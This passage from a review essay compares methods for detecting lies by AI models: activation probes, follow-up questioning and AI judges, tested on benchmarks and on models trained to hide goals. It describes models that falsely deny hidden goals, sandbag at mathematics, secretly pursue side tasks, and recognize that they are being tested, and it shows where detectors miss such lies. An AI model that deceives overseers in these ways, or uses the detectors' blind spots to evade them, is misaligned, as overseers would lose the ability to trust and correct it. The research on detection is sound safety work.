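Liars' Bench (Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this problem. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest replies, all written by the four models under test and sorted into seven datasets. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it is under no pressure to lie. With the usual 1% threshold, probes trained on instruction pairs were near chance on most of the datasets.

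Moustafa and colleagues compared two kinds of probe on four of these datasets, using the model Mistral Small 3.1:

| What the model lies about | AUC, probe trained on other lies | AUC, probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 76% | 100% |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 40% | 100% |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 64% | 75% |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 14% | 94% |

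An AUC of 14% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so reversing the probe's scores would produce a good detector, but nobody would know to reverse them without labeled examples of this kind of lie.

In the last row, a model says it doesn't know something, although it answers the question correctly in other settings. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowing the answer therefore gives an AUC of 91.6% without reading any activations. A probe could get a high score by detecting the same wording.

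To rule out differences in wording, the team compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The team had built its main probes by recording Llama's activations while it played deceptive and honest characters. These probes were no better at telling the lies from the honest replies than randomly chosen directions in the activations.

A different probe worked better. To build it, the team put the same denial into the model's reply after questions it could answer and after questions nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details of real places, and compared the activations. The method resembles a Concealed Information Test, which also looks for knowledge instead of deceit. The probe separated true denials from false ones on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. The wording of the questions may have helped,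 since a program that read only the text told the two sets of training questions apart 95% of the time.

### Models trained to hide something

In many of these tests, researchers tell the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues wanted to know whether detectors also work on a model that has learned in training to conceal something. They doubted that existing models of this kind were lying, because a model can learn to repeat a false sentence without believing otherwise.

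Researchers trained 13 models, each with one of seven hidden behaviors, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they knew about their behavior. They trained one model to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine verb form. When asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information, although it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female.

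The researchers tested four detectors on these models and on the original models from which they had made them, which they told to lie about trivia. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 50%:

| Detector | What it reads | Told to lie | Trained to hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | Activations during the reply | 85% | 52% |
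| New "did you lie?" probe | Activations when the model answers that question | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no answers | 85% | 50% |
| Another AI model as judge | Written reasoning and reply | 95–97% | 82% |

The judge has an unfair advantage in the last column because the team discarded any reply whose written reasoning did not reveal the hidden belief. Goldowsky-Dill's probe was better at separating lies from honest replies than 52% suggests. Its AUC on the trained models was 75%, so it usually ranked a lie above an honest reply, but the threshold set on ordinary requests was badly placed.

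To find out whether training had caused the failure, the team took a model without that training and gave it the secret about the user's gender as an instruction. Goldowsky-Dill's probe had a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing, which suggests that it cannot detect this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe reached 85%, so training seems to have made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

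When 31 models were told to lie about trivia, all four detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones. This agrees with Boxo's result and is encouraging for advocates of probes, but the trend may not hold for models trained to deceive.

### More data and larger probes

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, published much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They argue that earlier probes were too small and trained on too few kinds of lie. The team collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most of them, a reply is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or a no. Some pair an honest reply with a false "no", and others pair a dishonest reply with a truthful "no", so the probe has to judge the last answer and cannot just look for signs of dishonesty anywhere in the transcript.

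The researchers compared simple linear probes with larger ones, including a small neural network that reads several layers and many tokens together. They tested the probes on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Some agents received only an ordinary task, and others were also told to do a second task secretly. After each action, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They recorded the probe's score with "No" written into the agent's reply, then with "Yes", and used the difference between the two scores as the measure of deception.

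Hakun's team did the same kind of subtraction with the reporter's brain scans, but the two conditions match far more closely here because the agent's two answers follow the same history and differ by one word.

On SHADE-Arena, a set of 14 scenarios, the best probe had an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best competing monitor, an AI model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In a second set of tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. These differences are small, but at a 1% false positive rate on the largest Qwen model, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps the agent took after beginning the secret task. Running the probe also takes far less computation than having a second large model read everything.

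The comparison has some weaknesses. Companies' systems blocked many requests to their strongest models, so the monitors the probes beat were mostly models that anyone can download. The team set each detector's threshold on the same episodes it used for testing. In the second set of tasks, a general question produced too many false alarms, so the team asked the agent about "a hidden side task", which assumes the examiner already knows what to look for.

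Hollinsworth's team also tested denials that a reader could not judge from the text. They used two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal that only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, the probe separated true denials from false ones with an AUC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

This result is the best evidence so far that activations can reveal a lie that cannot be detected from the words. The result was less consistent across the eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney's team. The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models, 81% and 83% for the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 63% for a model trained to do badly at mathematics. The researchers argue that this last model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it. They made the task easier by keeping only lies that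 a judge detected in the written reasoning and honest denials that it did not flag.

A simpler measurement, which needs no probe, did just as well. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" just before it answers "Did you respond truthfully?" Its median AUC over the eight models was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. These probabilities are also internal numbers, but the model computes them in the last step before the output, so reading earlier layers gave no overall advantage on these models.

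The team acknowledges that most of the training data is artificial, that only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning, and that nearly all the text came from models other than the ones tested. The probes therefore learned mostly from activations that a model produced while processing text it had not written. Performance was still improving when the team had used all its data, which suggests that a larger collection would help.

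### Probes compared with readers of text

The main behavioral method for AI is to have another model read the transcript. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that such monitors cannot detect knowledge a model has but doesn't express, and that they must become more capable as the models they monitor improve. Results from the Liars' Bench benchmark support the first point. A model judging transcripts was the strongest detector overall, but it could not detect false denials, because the text doesn't show whether the model being judged knows the answer.

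A judge has much more evidence to use when a model writes out its reasoning. On trivia, Cooney's judge reached 95% balanced accuracy on the reasoning model Qwen 3.6 27B, compared with 84% for Goldowsky-Dill's probe. On Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason in writing before it answers, the judge reached 53% and the probe 84%.

Researchers can also try to detect lies without access to activations, by questioning the model. *How to Catch an AI Liar (2023)* introduced a method that asks a fixed set of yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie, and trains a classifier on how the answers differ after lies and after honest replies. The method worked on models and situations outside its training data. In Cooney's tests, it matched the probes when models lied about trivia, but did no better than chance on models trained to hide something.

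The AI company Anthropic tried training models to answer the question "did you lie?" correctly. The AUC rose from 60% to 95% on kinds of lie included in the training, but was only about 70% to 75% on others. Like probes, behavioral detectors can therefore perform worse on new kinds of lie. Asking a larger model without special training often worked better.

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) was a contest that compared the two approaches directly. In one track, teams could read transcripts and question the suspect model, and in the other they could also use its internals. Cadenza Labs wanted to find out how much the internals add. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI, which led both tracks for most of the month, published its scores on the data used for the public rankings:

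| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Organizers' three probes | 56.5% to 64.4% |
| Organizers' text judge | 75.8% |
| EleutherAI's text-based detector | 92.6% |
| EleutherAI's detector with access to internals | 94.5% |

According to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, the text-based detector used a small model that first answered the user's question without seeing the reply being checked. It then listed the claims in that reply and judged whether any were false. This works when a lie concerns a fact that the small model knows, but the same test would also flag an honest witness who remembers a blue car as red.

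Access to internals added about two percentage points, mostly from showing the suspect model its own conversation, asking whether the reply was honest, and reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The team used an activation probe only when the transcript involved software tools and contained no claims to check. All five linear probes the team tested ranked honest replies above lies on at least one new dataset. Al Zami and colleagues report that the winner of the internals track on the final, unseen data also relied on the suspect model's judgment of its own transcript.

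### How many lies an alarm would catch

These comparisons mostly use the AUC, but a monitor that runs all day needs a threshold with very few false alarms. In *AgentDecept (2026)*, a probe for detecting agents that falsify information had an AUC of 97.9%, but it caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral conversation turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. If false alarms are independent, an honest agent that takes 30 turns still has a 45% chance of triggering at least one at the 2% setting.

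The agents in that test were Google's Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. Because the probe never measured anything inside the lying agent, its high AUC must come from signs of falsification in the transcripts that GLM-4.7-Flash's activations encoded.

Al Zami's team set detection thresholds using each dataset's own honest answers, an advantage a real monitor probably wouldn't have. They let each of six detectors flag 1% of those answers, and the best detector on any model caught 47% of the lies. If a monitor with those rates checked 100,000 replies, 100 of them lies, it would flag 47 lies and 999 honest replies. About one alarm in 22 would be correct, and the monitor would miss 53 lies.

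## Do AI readouts share the weaknesses of human lie detection?

A monitor that raises about 21 false alarms for every real one has the same problem as a polygraph used to find ten spies among 10,000 employees. Other weaknesses of human lie detection also have counterparts in AI. Researchers struggle to establish who lied, the signal may come from something that accompanies lying, and results from volunteers may not hold for suspects. However, researchers can do things to a language model that they could never do to a person.

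### When does a model believe something?

Researchers can be sure what the participants in a mock crime believe, because someone who took a ring knows that he took it. It is much harder to be sure what a language model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the main obstacle to progress is the lack of examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

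According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as an agent with that belief. If a dog keeps returning to a closed cupboard, we conclude that it believes there is food inside, because we know that dogs want food. We don't know what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so its behavior is weaker evidence of its beliefs. A chatbot also does little except produce text, so when it contradicts itself, there is often no action to show which statement it believes.

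Instructions may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they gave it obviously fictional roles, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They think the Qwen instruction may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

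Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid some of these problems by looking for any statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it is trying to deceive anyone. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

1. **Context.** The conversation contains clear evidence, such as the output of a software tool.
2. **Neutral questioning.** The model has an incentive to say one thing, but says the opposite when researchers remove the incentive and change as little else as possible.
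3. **Training.** The model learned from data that it could reproduce well only by absorbing the fact.

The first kind is the most secure, but it cannot reveal a hidden goal that the conversation never mentions.

To use the second kind, the team asked the model each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the questions it always answered the same way. They then added a hint, presented as an answer key, that led the model to switch. Like a student shown an answer key, the model could have been pretending to agree or could have changed its mind. The team partly avoided this difficulty by asking afterward whether the model would have given the same answer without the key, because "yes" is false in either case.

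The third kind is uncertain because training may not produce the intended belief. Hollinsworth's team suspects this happened with the model trained to do badly at mathematics. As further evidence, the team cites the activation probe's AUC on that model, which rose from 63% to 93% when the conversation included an example of the bad performance. The team may be right, but a faulty detector could produce the same result, and deciding between the two explanations requires another way to find out what the model believes.

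Cooney and colleagues describe a circular problem in testing AI lie detectors. Showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose. Polygraph field studies have a similar bias, because they mostly include lies that ended in a confession.

Confessions are unreliable in models too. Cooney's team put 40 questions to Llama 3.3 70B about each of four habits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations. It confessed to each habit in seven or eight of the 40 answers. Two newer Qwen models confessed at most once per habit.

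Even labels that look simple can be wrong. One part of Liars' Bench labels some wrong answers to hazardous science questions as lies. Cooney's team checked the source questions with a model that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and it flagged about 30% of them as faulty. It disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the replies labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. The checking model also makes mistakes, but if it is even roughly right, a perfect detector would score badly on this data.

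### Fiction, role-play and recognition

The classifier that Lee's team trained on lies in a money game was nearly as good at identifying selfish choices that involved no lie. Activation probes have a similar fault. Natarajan and colleagues cite two examples. Parrack and colleagues (2025) found that probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive, and Levy (2024) found that a related classifier caught most lies but had low specificity. Levy's classifier seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

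Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones and found that it misclassified the negations of statements from its training data. A probe that rated both "The Earth orbits the Sun" and "The Earth does not orbit the Sun" as true would not be measuring what the model believes.

When a model is playing a role, it can be unclear whether a probe is wrong to flag its reply as deceptive. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who has hidden a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, and added stage directions about its posture and expression. This would be dishonest under MASK's scoring, but Smith and colleagues compare it to an actor speaking lines. A probe that flags the reply would be correct by MASK's standard, but a researcher testing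 for false alarms on fiction might count the flag as an error. The insider trading test, on which an early probe did very well, is ambiguous in the same way because the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

Advocates of probes can reply that researchers know how to remove confounds, as Lee's team partly did with selfishness. Writing thousands of matched control conversations for a model is also much easier than scanning thousands of people. Hollinsworth's team balanced its training data in this way, but still warns that false alarms may be a challenge in real use.

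Some psychologists who doubted that any signal is specific to lying turned to tests of recognition. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, makes the same move by adapting the Concealed Information Test. The model reads a multiple-choice question, and he records its activations at the last token of each option. Using questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, he calculates:

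recognition direction = average of (activations for the correct option − mean activations for the wrong options)

For a new question, he multiplies each option's activations by this direction and adds up the results. He takes the option with the highest total to be the one the model recognizes as correct.

Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The method picked out the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% for questions the models could not answer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The method also worked on models trained to hide what they knew. After training intended to remove hazardous knowledge from one model, recognition of the right option fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. The method can therefore help an auditor tell whether a model is withholding an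 answer or doesn't know it.

This test has the same limits as the human version. A model may recognize the right answer but give a wrong one because the user asked for a wrong answer, so recognition does not prove lying. Weak recognition is ambiguous, because the model may have lost the knowledge or never had it. The method also needs a list of possible answers.

Reading the activations improved detection only modestly. Dingeto compared his activation-based detector with one based on the model's outputs, using two models that other researchers had altered to hide what they knew. The activations gave AUCs of 89% and 85%, the outputs gave 85% and 86%, and the two combined gave 93% and 90%.

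### Lies told on instruction

Probes, like most brain-scan classifiers, learn mainly from instructed lies. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe had an AUC of 98.4% on a game in which the model was told to lie. On MASK questions where pressure led a model to contradict facts it knew, the same probe's AUC was 37.4%, which is worse than guessing. The best specialized probe reached 69.7%. The detectors that Cooney's team tested also did much worse on models trained to hide something than on models told to lie.

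Smith and colleagues compare deception in animals and people to explain why a detector that works on one kind of deception may fail on another. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to conclude. These two kinds of deception may have little in common internally. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. The most dangerous AI deception would resemble the bluff, and researchers have few confirmed examples of it.

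The models may also respond to the scenarios as tests rather than as real instructions. When Smith's team asked, the larger and newer models generally described most MASK scenarios as implausible as real instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer had written them. The team's questions may have prompted this suspicion. Brain-imaging studies have a similar problem, because volunteers in a scanner know that they are in an experiment.

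Hollinsworth's team gave the best reply by testing its probes on false statements that nobody had asked for. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive subjects. The team asked such models 90 questions and had another AI model judge the answers. On all but the smallest model, every probe separated the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUC of at least 98%. This is good evidence that probes can work beyond instructed lies. However, the team used only answers that the judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, and the two groups differed in wording, so the probes may have partly detected the style of official statements.

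The same team also found a serious failure of the probe. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers who asked about renting computer chips toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. With customers on the free plan, the model behaved normally but still denied the goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials, no more than its false positive rate. An auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would have missed the goal. The researchers suggest that the model plays a different character for free customers, and that this character "believes" it has no hidden goal.

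Training can also change the activations that a detector relies on, so a good result on one model may not hold for a model trained differently.

### One lie in a thousand

Suppose a company monitored everything a model wrote with a detector as accurate as Hollinsworth's probe was on the identical denials, catching 94% of lies and wrongly flagging 3% of honest answers. If one statement in 1,000 was a lie, the base-rate formula gives

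share of flagged statements that are lies = (0.94 × 0.001) / (0.94 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.999) = about 3%

For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.09%.

A flag is more likely to be correct when an auditor asks one model about one suspected goal. If the auditor thinks before testing that there is a 10% chance that the model has the goal, a flag raises that chance to about 78%. Polygraph tests have the same advantage when detectives use them on a suspect rather than to screen a workforce.

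Companies can also treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. The same defense of polygraph screening is weak because agencies have no accurate second test for spies. AI companies are in a better position when the suspected lie is about an action. For example, a reviewer can check the log if an agent denies deleting a file, but there may be nothing to check if a model denies having a hidden goal.

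### What researchers can do to a model

A researcher with a copy of a model has four advantages over someone testing a person.

Researchers can record every activation in an AI model almost exactly. Lee's team needed about 20 answers of each kind to get a clear signal from a brain scan, whereas a model's activations are readable after a single answer. This solves the problem of a noisy instrument, but confounds remain because a lie and a line of fictional dialogue may produce similar activations. Outside auditors also need the developer's permission to record them unless the model is public.

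Researchers can repeat a test on an AI model from exactly the same starting point, because the model does not change between tests unless someone trains it further. By contrast, some people who practiced a countermeasure against the P300 test were still harder to detect a week after they stopped using it. With a model, a researcher can alter one word and attribute any difference in the result to that word. But repeating an identical test only repeats its mistakes. Someone who can run unlimited variations could also keep trying until one gives the desired result, so a reviewer would need to see all the attempts.

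The third advantage is that researchers can change a model's internal state and observe the effect. Dingeto added his recognition direction to the activations for a wrong option. Gemma 2 then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% when he added random directions. A direction associated with the option's letter had no effect. This is evidence that the model uses the signal when it chooses an answer, which a correlation between brain scans and lies cannot establish. But most answers did not change, and Dingeto does not claim that the model needs the signal. The experiment also tested recognition, so it does not identify a cause of lying.

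Finally, researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal, along with an honest version for comparison, so they know what they trained without needing a confession. But the model may not hold the intended belief. When Cooney's team gave new tasks to an earlier model trained to treat users as female, it assumed they were male 23% of the time. The team's own models acted on the intended gender in 60% of cases with one version of Qwen and 78% with a newer one. Even a model that has absorbed its goal may not resemble one that learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

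### Can behavior be left out?

Some researchers think that only internal evidence can support claims about whether an advanced model is honest, since they expect a sufficiently capable deceiver to behave almost exactly like an honest model. Hollinsworth's test of identical denials supports this view, because no reader could have told from the words which model was lying. Dingeto makes a similar argument about wrong answers, which may look the same whether a model is hiding its knowledge or has none.

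Others think that internal evidence means little without behavior. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply a framework by the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system does, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Someone who examined only the gears of a cash register, for example, might not realize that it adds numbers. Neuroscientists have mapped every neuron and connection in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map alone was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. He and colleagues observe that AI research on deception has mostly studied the parts and has paid less attention to what should count as lying for a model and what deception does for it.

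Smith and colleagues agree that claims about mental states ultimately rest on behavior, because such claims predict what an agent would do in other situations. They add that there may be no single internal signal of deception. A chess program may often make a move that players would call a discovered attack without any part of the program representing that idea, because each move could come from a separate search of the possibilities.

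The two positions are compatible up to a point. Hollinsworth's team needed to know how it had trained the two models and how they behaved before it could say that the probe was right. The team could then use the probe where the models' words revealed nothing. The two sides disagree about whether a signal that researchers have checked in cases they understand means the same thing in cases they don't. It probably does for some models and some lies, as the test of identical denials suggests, but the Bird Labs model shows that the signal can disappear when the same model takes on a different role. If a model's behavior provided no evidence of whether it was lying, nobody could check the probe's reading, just as nobody could check whether Semrau's denials were lies.

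### What a Daubert-style review would ask

No rule requires AI developers to meet the Daubert standard when they use a lie detector on their own models. But its questions are useful to anyone deciding how much to trust one:

| Question | Current answer for AI lie detectors |
|---|---|
| Can researchers test the method, and have they? | Yes. Several teams have released data, models or probes, and Cooney's attempt to rebuild a probe exposed an error in its threshold |
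| Has it gone through peer review? | Some work has. Natarajan's study appeared at a leading machine learning conference |
| What is the error rate? | Known for particular test sets, but not for lies that arise in ordinary use |
| Are there standards for carrying it out? | Teams choose their own thresholds, follow-up questions and definitions of a lie |
| Do the relevant scientists accept it? | For some uses. Hollinsworth's team recommends probes for monitoring risky models, but Cooney's team finds that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes |
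| Does it fit this case? | Only if researchers have tested it on this model, in this role, with this kind of lie |

Answering the last question requires testing a detector on lies it was not trained on. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a separate probe for each of four models, then tests each probe on other kinds of lies.

How strict the review should be depends on what the developer wants to prove, as Schauer argued about courts. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several from a "strong hope" that they will justify statements such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95% probability". A detector with many false alarms could still be useful for the first purpose if people investigate what it flags.

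For the second purpose, the developer would rely on the detector finding nothing. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal like the one in the Bird Labs model, and the probe then does not flag the model's denial. The chance falls to about 0.7% at the error rates measured with business customers, but stays at 10% at those measured with free customers.
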